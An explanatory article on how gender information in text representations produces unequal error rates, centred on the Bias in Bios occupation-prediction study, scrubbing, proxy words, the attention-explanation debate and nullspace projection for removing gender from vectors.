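# How gender and other attributes encoded in text representations lead to unequal errors in occupation prediction, coreference and sentiment analysis

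## Background: representations, sensitive attributes and error gaps

Text classification is the automatic sorting of texts into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or praise and complaint. A program first converts each text into a list of numbers, called the text representation, and a classifier then computes a label from those numbers. The representation keeps many of the regularities of the text, including traces of who wrote it or whom it describes. Gender, race, age and disability are sensitive attributes, often called "protected attributes", which are personal characteristics on which unequal treatment is a concern. Since the late 2010s, researchers have studied whether traces of these attributes in the representation lead to more wrong labels for some groups than for others.

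Three tasks recur in that research. In occupation prediction, a classifier receives a biography without its job title and predicts the person's job. Given "She spends two mornings a week at a free clinic for diabetes patients", it might choose nurse, physician or dietitian. The best-known collection of such biographies comes from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). Coreference resolution works out which words in a text refer to the same person. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". A human reader takes "she" to be the farmer, but a system trained on text in which most farmers are male may link it to the nurse. Sentiment analysis scores the feeling or opinion in a text. "My sister was furious about the delay" should score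 as strongly negative, and just as negative with "brother" in place of "sister".

A wrong label can deny someone an opportunity, as when a recruiting tool passes over a qualified surgeon. Researchers call this allocational harm. Representational harm is a demeaning or stereotyped portrayal of a group, which *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) counts as damaging in its own right. The two can occur together, as in an example from *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) of customer support software that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's.

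### How text becomes numbers

The simplest representation gives every word in the vocabulary its own position in a list and records how often the word occurs in the text, or just whether it occurs. With a vocabulary of six words (she, he, patients, clinic, software, team), the sentence "She sees patients at a clinic" becomes (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0). Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of words, so nearly all the entries are zero. An advantage of word counts is that each position stands for a known word, so the position for "she" is easy to find and remove. Deleting names, pronouns and titles from a text before representing it is called scrubbing. The drawback of word counts is that they treat "nurse" and "nursing" as no more related than "nurse" and "granite".

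Embeddings address that drawback. An embedding is a learned vector (a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space) for a word, sentence or document, placed so that similar uses lie close together. The idea behind it, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, is that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The most basic version takes each word in a large body of text and counts the other words that appear near it, say within four words on either side. Suppose that a body of text mentions three invented occupations, with these counts of nearby words:

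| | she | he | patients | engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dorvic | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| melner | 15 | 65 | 40 | 0 |
| quaster | 10 | 70 | 0 | 40 |

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the lengths of both vectors. For counts, it runs from 0 (no contexts in common) to 1 (the same contexts in the same proportions). On the last two columns alone, dorvic and melner have a cosine of 1, since both occupations deal with patients, and quaster has a cosine of 0 with either. Including the pronoun columns lowers the cosine of melner and dorvic to 0.65 and raises that of melner and quaster to 0.74. Melner is now closer to a trade that works on engines than to the other medical occupation, only because melners and quasters are both mostly men. This happens even though nobody labelled any word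 for gender, because pronouns are counted as context like other words.

Widely used embeddings compress this information. The word2vec method trains a classifier to predict whether one word is likely to occur near another, using real neighbours from text as positive examples and randomly drawn words as negative ones. Each training step moves a word's vector toward those of its real neighbours and away from those of the random words. After training, researchers keep the vectors, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers per word, and ignore the predictions. The individual numbers have no clear meaning, so there is no longer a column for "she" that could be deleted.

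De-Arteaga and colleagues represent a whole biography by averaging the vectors of its words. The vectors come from fastText, a relative of word2vec that also learns vectors for fragments of words. Averaging discards word order and makes small shared leanings more prominent. If the vectors of forty words each lean slightly toward the contexts of "she", their average does too, while their unrelated differences partly cancel out.

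Word2vec and fastText give a word the same vector wherever it appears, while a contextual encoder computes a different vector for the word in each sentence. The standard example is BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018. It is trained to predict a hidden word in a text from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). If the hidden word is the pronoun in "The nurse said that ___ was tired", a model that has stored which pronoun usually goes with "nurse" will predict it correctly more often, so the training favours storing that association. In a sentence that contains "he", the vectors for "nurse", "clinic" and "tired" can all carry some information about the pronoun. Discarding the pronoun's own vector afterwards leaves that information in the other vectors, so anyone who wants to remove the pronoun's influence has to delete it before the encoder runs.

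### Probes and leakage

No one can read gender off 300 numbers without names, so researchers train a second classifier to do it. This probe takes the finished representation as its input and learns to predict the attribute. In the common linear form, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out, the prediction is

$$\hat{a} = g(Wh + b),$$

where *h* is the representation, *W* and *b* are the weights that the probe learns, and *g* turns the resulting score into an answer. The representation itself stays fixed throughout. The experimenter then measures how often the probe is right on texts that played no part in its training.

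Leakage is how much better the probe does than guessing. If 80 percent of the biographies describe women, always answering "woman" is right 80 percent of the time, so a probe that reaches 82 percent is only slightly better than guessing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews stricter comparisons, including one that trains the same probe on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracts that score from the real one. A low score does not prove that the representation lacks gender information, because a straight-line rule can miss a pattern that a more flexible probe would find. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) measures leakage both in the hidden representation and in the scores that the classifier gives to the possible labels.

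### Counting errors by group

Leakage is a property of the representation, so finding out whether predictions are equally good for different groups requires counting errors. As an invented example, suppose a classifier processes the biographies of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and we look only at its answers about one occupation, surgeon.

| | Surgeons it labels "surgeon" | Surgeons it misses | Others it labels "surgeon" | Others it gives another label |
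|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 160 | 40 | 40 | 760 |
| Women | 60 | 40 | 15 | 885 |

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of people in a class whom the classifier correctly puts in that class. Here it is 80 percent for men (160 out of 200) and 60 percent for women (60 out of 100). The TPR gap is one group's TPR minus another's within a single class. For surgeons, the gap for women minus men is minus 20 percentage points. The false positive rate is the share of people outside the class whom the classifier wrongly puts in it. It is 5 percent for men (40 out of 800) and 1.7 percent for women (15 out of 900). Precision is the share of people the classifier puts in a class who truly belong to it. For surgeons, it is 80 percent for both men (160 out of 200) and women (60 out of 75).

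So a recruiter who checks only precision will see no problem, although the classifier misses female surgeons at twice the rate of male ones. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because it is higher for women (94.5 percent) than for men (92 percent). This is because most of the women are not surgeons, and the classifier rarely labels them as surgeons.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the TPR comparison its usual name. A classifier satisfies equal opportunity if the people who truly qualify have the same chance of a positive answer in each group:

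$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1).$$

*Y* is the true label, *Ŷ* the prediction and *A* the group. A stricter condition, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates. A perfect classifier meets both conditions, whatever the proportions of the groups in each class. But demographic parity, an older criterion, requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group, so if 20 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women are surgeons, a classifier that labelled everyone correctly would fail it.

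Hardt and colleagues had in mind yes-or-no decisions, such as loans, where everybody wants the same outcome. Studies of occupation prediction extend the idea by treating each occupation in turn as the "yes", which gives one gap per occupation. A common way to combine the gaps is to square them, average the squares and take the square root. Squaring stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling. If the gap is plus 10 points for nurses and minus 10 for surgeons, the plain average is zero, but the combined figure is 10.

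Studies of error gaps differ in whose group they consider. With biographies, it is the group of the person described. In coreference and much work on sentiment, it is the group of a person mentioned in the sentence. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that fairness to users is different and requires equal performance on texts that women and men write or read. A system could process sentences about women without error and still perform badly on sentences written by women.

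### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the words that signal a group. The tester runs both through the system and compares the outputs. In sentiment analysis, the tester doesn't need to know the correct score, because the two scores should match. Keeping the pair minimal is the difficult part. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with sentences about a Black woman and a White man who both love a song. If a system scored those two sentences differently, the tester could not tell whether race or gender caused the difference.

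Coreference pairs have correct answers, so they can also yield error rates. In the farmer sentence, "he was screaming" is pro-stereotypical, meaning that the correct answer matches the occupation's majority gender, and "she was screaming" is anti-stereotypical. The measure of bias is the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of sentence.

The pair test measures how a model's prediction changes when the gendered words in a text are swapped. An error gap compares results for real men and women, whose texts may differ in many other ways. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that swapping the pronouns in a biography shows what the classifier would predict with the other pronouns, but not what it would predict if the person were of the other gender, because schooling, specialism and turns of phrase might then differ too. Once scrubbing removes the pronouns, two biographies that differed only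 in pronouns become identical, so the pair test finds no difference. A TPR gap can remain because the text may still contain proxies, which are features other than the sensitive attribute that let a model infer it. Conversely, individual predictions can depend on gender while the gap stays at zero, if swapping pronouns makes some correct predictions wrong and equally many wrong predictions correct within each group.

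### Recoverable, used, unequal

Arguments about bias in text representations often conflate three claims: that a sensitive attribute is recoverable from the representation, that the classifier uses it, and that the classifier's errors are unequal across groups. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) use "representational fairness" to mean that nobody can recover the attribute from the representation, and "empirical fairness" to mean that performance is equal across groups. Showing that the classifier uses the attribute requires separate evidence.

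A classifier may not use information that a probe can recover from its representation, because the probe and the classifier learn their weights separately. If a representation had just two numbers, one reflecting gendered wording and the other hospital vocabulary, a probe could predict gender from the first while an occupation classifier gave it a weight of zero and used only the second. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) identifies pretrained word embeddings as one source of such unused information, since they contain what they encoded in earlier training whether or not the new task needs it. Establishing use requires changing the information and checking whether the predictions change. A minimal pair changes it in the text, while *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the property from the representation inside the model.

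The label itself can also leak gender. If 90 percent of the nurses in a dataset are women and 85 percent of the surgeons are men, a probe can predict gender far better than chance from a perfect classifier's answers, even though the classifier makes no errors and so has no error gap. For this reason, De-Arteaga and colleagues use equal numbers of men and women from each occupation when they test whether gender can be recovered from scrubbed biographies.

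A classifier that uses gender does not necessarily make unequal errors. Gender may move a score from 0.9 to 0.8 without changing the predicted label. Using gender can even narrow an error gap. Suppose that nine in ten male surgeons have at least three surgical terms in their biographies, and that nine in ten female surgeons have at least two, but many have only two. A classifier that ignores gender and requires three terms will miss many of the women. If it uses gender and requires only two terms from women, it will find 90 percent of both groups, though perhaps with more false positives among women. Hardt and colleagues propose a remedy of this type, which sets thresholds separately for each group. One of the methods that Shen and colleagues compare also deliberately gives the classifier demographic information.

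De-Arteaga and colleagues show that if the texts of men and women within an occupation had exactly the same statistical distribution, any classifier working from those texts alone would have the same TPR for both. A real gap in such a classifier therefore means that the two groups' texts differ in some way. This is the reason for trying to remove gender altogether, but removal is hard because many other features also predict it. Hardt and colleagues call such features "redundant encodings", and they remain when the attribute itself is dropped. However, the gap does not show that the classifier is inferring anyone's group. For example, female surgeons in a dataset might more often work in a specialism whose vocabulary the classifier handles badly. Cabello and colleagues mention dyslexic writers, whose spelling varies more than other people's, so a classifier may do worse on their texts even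 when they are proportionally represented in the training data.

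## Predicting occupations from 397,340 online biographies

In 2019, De-Arteaga and colleagues created the "Bias in Bios" collection to measure how reliably a classifier recognises women and men in the same occupation. They had in mind online recruiting, where recruiters often browse candidates' websites to work out each person's current job. A program could do this instead, but if it recognises male surgeons more reliably than female ones, fewer women will hear about openings for surgeons.

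### Finding and labelling the biographies

The biographies come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched sixteen of its crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines of English text that began with two capitalised words, as a name does, followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of occupations. "Maria Lopez is a pediatric dentist" would match. They kept the 28 most frequent titles in a small sample of the archive and merged some variants, so an economics professor counts as a professor. They treated entries with the same name and occupation as duplicates unless the middle names conflicted. This left 397,340 biographies with a median length of 72 words. Nearly 30 percent (118,400) describe professors, while the rarest occupation, rapper, has 1,406.

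The occupation label comes from each biography's opening sentence, so nobody had to label the data by hand. The classifier sees only the text after that sentence, which would give the answer away. Microsoft's published code for rebuilding the dataset marks where the first sentence ends and takes each person's gender from the pronouns. Such biographies are usually written in the third person by the subject or someone who knows them, so the pronouns are probably the ones the subject uses. *MultiContrievers* (2024) checked 20 random biographies by hand and found no disagreements with the labels, though the sample is small.

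Most of the occupations skew toward one gender. The rebuilt copy that *Balancing the Scales* (2024) describes has 17,236 female and 1,735 male nurses, but 1,972 female and 11,301 male surgeons. Physicians are almost evenly divided. De-Arteaga and colleagues split the biographies within each occupation, using 65 percent (258,370 in total) for training, 10 percent (39,635) for validation and 25 percent (99,335) for testing. This leaves some groups with very few test biographies. The rebuilt copy has only 136 female rappers, so about 34 would fall in the test set, and one more mistake would lower their TPR by about three percentage points.

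The collection of De-Arteaga and colleagues now also circulates in a slightly smaller copy, with 396,189 biographies, of which 53.9 percent describe men.

### Three representations and their classifiers

The simplest of the three representations records only whether each word occurs in the biography (1) or not (0). A logistic regression classifier learns a weight for every word, adds up the weights of the words present and converts the sum into a probability. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained one yes-or-no classifier of this kind for each occupation and took the occupation with the highest score as the prediction.

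The averaged fastText embeddings use the same kind of classifier, with the average vector as input in place of the 0s and 1s.

The remaining representation comes from a recurrent neural network, a model that processes a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers as it goes. This one runs over the biography forwards and backwards and joins the results, so that each word *t* receives a vector *hₜ* that depends on the words around it. An attention mechanism then decides how much each word counts:

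$$u_t = w^\top \tanh(W h_t + b), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{u_t}}{\sum_s e^{u_s}}, \qquad x = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t.$$

The network computes a score *uₜ* for each word and turns the scores into attention weights *αₜ*, which are positive and add up to 1. The representation *x* is the weighted sum of the word vectors, and a final layer converts it into 28 probabilities. Training adjusts all these parts together, so the network can learn to give some words far more weight than others. When De-Arteaga and colleagues ran it on an excerpt from Bill Gates's Wikipedia biography, it gave "software" and "architect" very large weights and predicted software engineer. Transformer models such as BERT have since largely replaced such networks.

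Each of the three classifiers came in two versions: one for the full text, and one for scrubbed text.

### Gaps that follow the gender balance

On the full text, the word-based classifier correctly labelled 71 percent of male surgeons and 54.5 percent of female surgeons, a true positive rate (TPR) gap of minus 16.5 percentage points for women. The classifier tends to have a lower TPR for whichever gender is the minority in an occupation.

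De-Arteaga and colleagues summarised this pattern by correlating the share of women in each of the 28 occupations with the TPR gap for women. A correlation of 1 would mean that the gap rises in a straight line with the share of women, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Representation | Correlation, full text | Correlation, scrubbed text | Predictions that change when gender words are swapped |
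|---|---|---|---|
| Words present or absent | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

A classifier trained to maximize overall accuracy will produce this pattern. In the counts from *Balancing the Scales*, female physicians outnumber female surgeons by about ten to one, while male physicians outnumber male surgeons by less than two to one. If a biography mentions a hospital and a medical degree but doesn't show whether the person is a physician or a surgeon, "physician" is therefore much more likely to be correct when the pronoun is "she" than when it is "he". Using the pronoun raises overall accuracy but makes the classifier more likely to mislabel female surgeons.

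### Swapping the pronouns

To test whether the classifiers used gender words, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the first name from every test biography, swapped the other gender words for their counterparts ("she" for "he", "his" for "her") and ran the classifiers again. The last column of the table above gives the results. The classifier using averaged embeddings was the most sensitive, predicting a different occupation for about 12,100 of the 99,335 people. Replacing every "she" probably shifts the average in a direction in which the embeddings of many other words also have a component. Some of the changes may come from deleting the names rather than swapping the other words.

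De-Arteaga and colleagues then looked at people whom the word-based classifier labelled correctly only after the swap. The table lists the most common confusions. It also shows the share of people in each occupation who are the same gender as the misclassified person, calculated from the counts in *Balancing the Scales*.

| Person | True occupation (share of own gender) | Label before the swap (share of own gender) | Reported frequency |
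|---|---|---|---|
| Man | paralegal (15%) | attorney (62%) | 7.1% |
| Man | interior designer (19%) | architect (76%) | 4.7% |
| Man | dietitian (7%) | professor (55%) | 4.3% |
| Man | interior designer (19%) | photographer (64%) | 3.5% |
| Man | yoga teacher (15%) | teacher (40%) | 3.3% |
| Woman | rapper (10%) | model (83%) | 14.7% |
| Woman | pastor (24%) | teacher (60%) | 8.5% |
| Woman | software engineer (16%) | professor (45%) | 6.5% |
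| Woman | surgeon (15%) | professor (45%) | 4.8% |
| Woman | surgeon (15%) | physician (51%) | 3.8% |

In all ten pairs, the wrong label is an occupation in which the person's gender is more common. The order of the pairs is more reliable than the frequencies. De-Arteaga and colleagues define each frequency as a share of all the people of that gender and occupation who are classified correctly only after the swap. For each gender and occupation, those shares would add up to 100 percent across the 27 possible wrong labels, an average of 3.7 percent. Nearly every occupation should therefore have at least one share above that, so a figure of 3.3 percent could not be among the five highest.

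Some of the confusions are not clear mistakes. Surgeons are physicians, and those at university hospitals may also be professors, so the "true" label depends on which title the person put in the opening sentence. But this ambiguity does not explain why the predicted occupation changes with the pronoun.

### How a gap compounds an imbalance

If a recruiter relies on such a classifier, a minority in an occupation becomes an even smaller minority among the people the recruiter finds. De-Arteaga and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let *π* be the share of women in an occupation, and let *T_w* and *T_m* be the TPRs for women and men. If *π* is below one half and *T_w* is below *T_m*, then women make up a smaller share than *π* of the people the classifier correctly identifies.

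The proof takes one application of Bayes' theorem. A randomly chosen member of the occupation is a woman whom the classifier finds with probability *πT_w*, and a man whom it finds with probability (1 − *π*)*T_m*. The share of women among those found is therefore

$$\frac{\pi T_w}{\pi T_w + (1-\pi)T_m}.$$

The denominator is a weighted average of the two TPRs. If *T_w* is the smaller of them, the average is larger than *T_w*, so the fraction is smaller than *π*. This holds for any share of women between 0 and 1, but the change worsens the imbalance only if women are in the minority. If women were the majority and had the lower TPR, the people found would be more evenly balanced than the occupation.

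In the test set, 14.6 percent of the surgeons are women, or 146 women and 854 men in every 1,000 surgeons. The classifier has a true positive rate (TPR) of 54.5 percent for women and 71 percent for men, so it correctly identifies about 80 of the women and 606 of the men. Women make up 11.6 percent of these, and the ratio of women to men falls to about 0.77 (0.545/0.71) of its value in the test set.

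The theorem covers only people whom the classifier labels correctly. A recruiter's list of "surgeons" would also include people wrongly labeled as surgeons, and their gender balance could reduce or worsen the effect.

De-Arteaga and colleagues connect the result to legal philosopher Deborah Hellman's work on compounding injustice. On this view, we have a general duty not to harm people through actions that are informed by an injustice they have already suffered and that would add to it. Using a classifier that shrinks the share of women in surgery would violate that duty if past discrimination helps explain why so few surgeons are women.

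### Ten rounds of selection

One use of the classifier takes women from 14.6 to 11.6 percent of surgeons, which may seem a modest change. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated what happens when the people found in one round become the whole candidate pool for the next. They first fitted a straight line to the recurrent network's results for the different occupations, which gives a predicted gap for any share of women:

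$$\text{Gap}_t = \beta_1 \pi_t + \beta_0.$$

Since the gap equals *T_w* minus *T_m*, the TPR for men is *T_w* minus the gap, and the next share of women follows from the same formula as before:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \frac{\pi_t T_w}{\pi_t T_w + (1-\pi_t)(T_w - \text{Gap}_t)}.$$

The line predicts only the difference between the TPRs, but the outcome also depends on their level. A gap of minus 20 points could mean TPRs of 60 percent for women and 80 percent for men, or 70 and 90 percent. Starting from 30 percent, the share of women would fall to 24.3 percent after one round in the first case and 25 percent in the second. The simulation therefore produces a band of possible values for each starting share. The imbalances grew over ten rounds. Because the line slopes upward, the gap also widens as the minority shrinks.

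Even without that widening, a constant surgeon ratio of 0.77 would reduce women's share of the pool from 14.6 percent to about 1.2 percent over ten rounds.

The simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its speed. It assumes that nobody enters the pool from outside and that anyone the classifier misses once leaves it permanently, whereas real professions take in new graduates every year and people find jobs in many ways. It also uses differences between occupations to predict changes within one. Surgery and nursing differ in much more than their share of women, so a line fitted across occupations may not describe what would happen in surgery if its share of women fell.

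### What scrubbing removes

For the scrubbed versions, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the subject's first name and eleven other words: *he*, *she*, *her*, *his*, *him*, *hers*, *himself*, *herself*, *mr*, *mrs* and *ms*. Removing these words shrank the TPR gaps and left overall accuracy roughly the same.

But the gaps remained very large for some occupations, and their correlation with the share of women fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74. The correlation measures how closely the gaps follow the gender balance, not their size, so it would not have changed if scrubbing had halved every gap. The figures after scrubbing show that the remaining gaps still mostly disadvantage whichever gender is in the minority, which is the condition for compounding.

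De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether gender could still be predicted from the scrubbed text by training probes on a sample balanced by gender within each occupation. Without that balance, occupation alone would predict gender correctly 62 percent of the time, according to *TaCo* (2023). De-Arteaga and colleagues kept only occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender, of which they report 21, and drew 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each. On a test set balanced in the same way, where random guessing is right half the time, the word-based probe was correct 65.5 percent of the time and the recurrent network 68.2 percent.

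These scores are well above chance, but the better probe was still wrong about almost one person in three. The information about gender is also spread across many words. When De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word's frequency against its correlation with gender, so many words had some correlation that they judged it infeasible to delete them all.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tried something close to that on CVs from eight US technology firms. They measured leakage as the chance that a gender classifier ranks a random man and a random woman in the right order, where 0.5 is guessing. After they removed names, gendered words and hobbies, the score was 0.82. Deleting a further 10,000 predictive features lowered it to 0.72, and deleting 40,000 lowered it to 0.54. A second model, which predicted whether an applicant would get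 a callback, began to lose accuracy once the gender score fell below about 0.7. The gender scores may overstate how well the method works, because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the gender classifier after each deletion, and a retrained one might have found other clues in the remaining words.

### Proxy words and the attention dispute

The occupation classifier may not use the gender information that can be recovered from a biography, so De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for signs that it relied on proxies for gender. They began with the recurrent network that predicts gender from scrubbed text and added up the attention weights each word received across the test biographies. In repeated runs, the same five words ranked near the top: *women*, *husband*, *mother*, *woman* and *female*.

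They then compared the weights that two occupation classifiers gave to these words, one trained on the full text and the other on scrubbed text. The classifier trained on scrubbed text gave more weight to "women" in every occupation, and more weight to the other four words as well. This suggests that it used these words as substitutes for the missing pronouns. The shift was smaller for "husband" and "wife".

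De-Arteaga and colleagues also took the network trained on scrubbed text and ran it on biographies that still contained "she". Although the word was absent from its training data, the network gave "she" a great deal of attention, more than the network trained on the full text did. This is probably because the fastText vector for "she" is close to those of words the network had learned to use. Anyone who scrubs the training data therefore also needs to scrub the texts given to the finished classifier.

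The attention weights for "women" were also above zero in occupations with little or no TPR gap, which is consistent with a classifier using gender without making unequal errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the network may use gender to tell apart occupations such as physician and surgeon, which have similar vocabulary but very different gender balances.

All of this depends on whether attention weights reveal what a prediction is based on, which was already in dispute in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks of much the same design, comparing each word's attention weight with the change in the prediction when they deleted that word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the two was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They also looked for different weights that would produce the same output. In one negative review,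 the network's attention was on "waste", but moving it to "was" left the prediction at 0.01 on a scale from negative to positive. They argued that if both sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that this shows only that the weights are not the only possible explanation. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, one text at a time, in a network that had learned them together with its other parameters. To test whether learned weights carry information, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred them to a much simpler model that processes each word without its context. In predicting diabetes from hospital records, the simple model scored 0.75 (where 1 is perfect) with the transferred weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself, 0.50 with weights trained to differ from the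 originals and 0.40 when every word counted equally. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention agrees poorly with other measures of importance.

Serrano and Smith (2019) argued in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that attention "noisily predicts" how much a part of the input matters but is not a reliable guide. How well attention explains a prediction is still unsettled. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), a study of legal texts, treats attention as a partial explanation and checks it by deleting the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the prediction changes.

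Likewise, the proxy evidence makes it likely that the network used words such as "women", but it does not measure how many predictions depended on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that retraining a network from a different random starting point can change its attention weights considerably on some datasets, so a difference between two trained networks may be partly due to chance.

Word-based classifiers avoid the dispute because each word's weight enters the prediction directly. *Social Norm Bias* (Cheng and Mackey, 2021), a follow-up study that De-Arteaga co-wrote, trained such classifiers on the same biographies after scrubbing. Across the six occupations with the most lopsided gender ratios, which include surgeon and nurse, "mom", "wife", "mother" and "husband" had substantial weights for predicting both occupation and gender. Much the same words had received high attention weights.

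### Could different specialisms explain the gaps?

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two explanations for the gender information that remains after scrubbing. Women and men may describe themselves differently, or they may do different work within the same occupation. Differences in the work alone could produce a large gap. For example, a scrubbed classifier might recognise 80 percent of orthopaedic surgeons and 50 percent of other surgeons, regardless of gender. If 70 percent of the men but only 15 percent of the women were orthopaedic surgeons, the TPRs would be 71 percent for men and 54.5 percent for women, the same as the study found with the gender words left in.

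The share of women varies by specialism. According to *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), women were 39.2 percent of active US physicians in 2025, but 67.2 percent of paediatricians and 7.0 percent of orthopaedic surgeons. AAMC's *Women are changing the face of medicine in America* reports that women were 24 percent of general surgeons and 11 percent of urologists in 2022. Within orthopaedics, *Exploring gender disparities in academic orthopaedic surgery faculty* found that women were 26.1 percent of the faculty in paediatric orthopaedics and 3.7 percent in adult joint reconstruction. Professors are the largest group in the dataset, and merging titles put those from every academic field under one label.

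Some of the words associated with gender in the biographies may also reflect a person's specialism. When *Null It Out* (2020) removed gender from the word-based representation, the words most affected included "specializes" and "orthopaedic" as well as pronouns. "Women", the strongest of the proxy words for gender, may sometimes reflect a specialism too, as in the biography of a physician who works in women's health.

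Three studies tested how much gender information remains when the type of work is held roughly constant. Parasurama and Sedoc paired each man's CV with that of a woman who had the same degree level and broad field of study, experience within two years of his, and similar skills. The matching reduced the gender score only from 0.88 to 0.85. After they removed names, gendered words and hobbies from the matched CVs, a simple word-based classifier still scored 0.75. The words that most suggested a man included "eagle" and "scout", and those that most suggested a woman included "ballet" and "wellesley", the name of a women's college. None of these words describes a technical specialism. However, the matching was fairly loose, so finer differences in the work may have remained.

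Field, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, matched each woman's Wikipedia article with a man's article that had similar category labels, such as an actress with an actor from the same country. Before matching, the words most typical of men included "season", "League" and "club", because far more of the men were athletes. After matching, these words were no longer near the top of the list, but "wife" was still typical of men and "husband" of women. The type of work therefore explained part of the difference in vocabulary, but not the words for spouses. If most married people in the articles have a spouse of the other gender, mentioning the spouse reveals the subject's gender even if the writer treats women and men alike.

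Cheng and Mackey ran the closest test, using the "Bias in Bios" biographies. They trained a model to tell women's scrubbed biographies from men's, giving both genders equal weight within each occupation, and it was 68 percent accurate. For each occupation, they then excluded any word that both its women and its men used significantly more than people in other occupations. This should exclude "orthopaedic" for surgeons, for example. Accuracy on the remaining words, about 40 percent of the vocabulary, averaged 61 percent.

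Cheng and Mackey also checked whether this leftover signal was related to the occupation predictions, by testing whether women whose biographies read more like men's received higher scores for their true occupation. With averaged embeddings, this advantage grew with the share of men in the occupation, with a correlation of 0.85 across occupations. The correlation was still 0.60 when they judged how feminine a biography was from the leftover words alone. The same change lowered the correlation from 0.80 to 0.52 for the word-based classifier, and from 0.46 to about zero for BERT.

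Specialism therefore seems to account for only part of the gender signal in the two simpler representations. It is harder to say how much of the TPR gap it explains, because none of these studies compared the TPRs of women and men within the same specialism. The dataset may be too small for that comparison. Testing uses a quarter of its 1,972 female surgeons, or about 490, and few of those are likely to be orthopaedic surgeons.

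### Whom and what the biographies cover

Inferring gender from "he" and "she" leaves out everyone who uses other pronouns, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge. Cheng and Mackey tried to fill this gap by collecting biographies with "they", "xe" and similar pronouns. Because "they" often refers to several people, the two had to check 2,000 biographies by hand. Professor was the only occupation with more than 20 usable examples, and its 21 were too few for a reliable result.

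The original study also considers no attribute other than gender. Researchers have since added a rough label for economic status to about 30 percent of the biographies, according to *Fair Enough* (2023). The label records whether the person's home country is wealthy, which the researchers inferred from places named in the biography's first sentence.

The method relies on English, where pronouns indicate gender but most job titles do not. It could not have assigned gender labels in Finnish or Turkish, which use the same pronoun for everyone. In Spanish or German, many job titles and some other words change with the person's gender, so deleting a short list of pronouns and titles such as "Mr." and "Ms." would leave many more signs of gender in the text.

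Finally, these biographies differ from job applications because their subjects already have the occupation in question, and the dataset records no hiring decisions. An employer or agent may have written some of the biographies, and the search pattern misses people who describe themselves in unusual ways. A hiring system that learns from past decisions by biased recruiters is trained on unfair labels, and Parasurama and Sedoc warn that it may then learn to use hobbies or writing style as a substitute for gender. "Bias in Bios" cannot reveal this problem, because a surgeon is correctly labeled as a surgeon whether or not she was treated fairly.

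## Removing gender from the vectors

Deleting pronouns from the biographies left large gaps between women and men because many other words also signal gender. Concept erasure leaves the text alone and instead changes the vectors that represent it, so that a probe can no longer predict an attribute such as gender. On the biographies, erasure usually narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The amount of gender information left in the vectors is also a poor predictor of the size of the remaining gap.

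### Projecting out a direction

In 2020, *Null It Out* introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method starts by training a linear probe to predict gender. The probe has one weight for each number in the representation, so its weights form a vector *w*. Its answer depends only on how far a biography's vector *x* extends in the direction of *w*. If *w* has length 1, the following projection removes that component:

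$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w.$$

Suppose *w* is (0.6, 0.8) and *x* is (2, 1). Their dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so we subtract 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from *x* and get (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of *w* with the new vector is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The same is true of every projected vector, so the probe now gives everyone the same score. The vectors whose dot product with *w* is zero make up its nullspace, which gives the method its name.

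One projection is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find another direction that partly predicts gender. INLP therefore trains a second probe on the projected vectors, projects its direction away too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the more common gender. Each round removes one dimension. INLP then retrains the final layer of the occupation classifier on the projected vectors.

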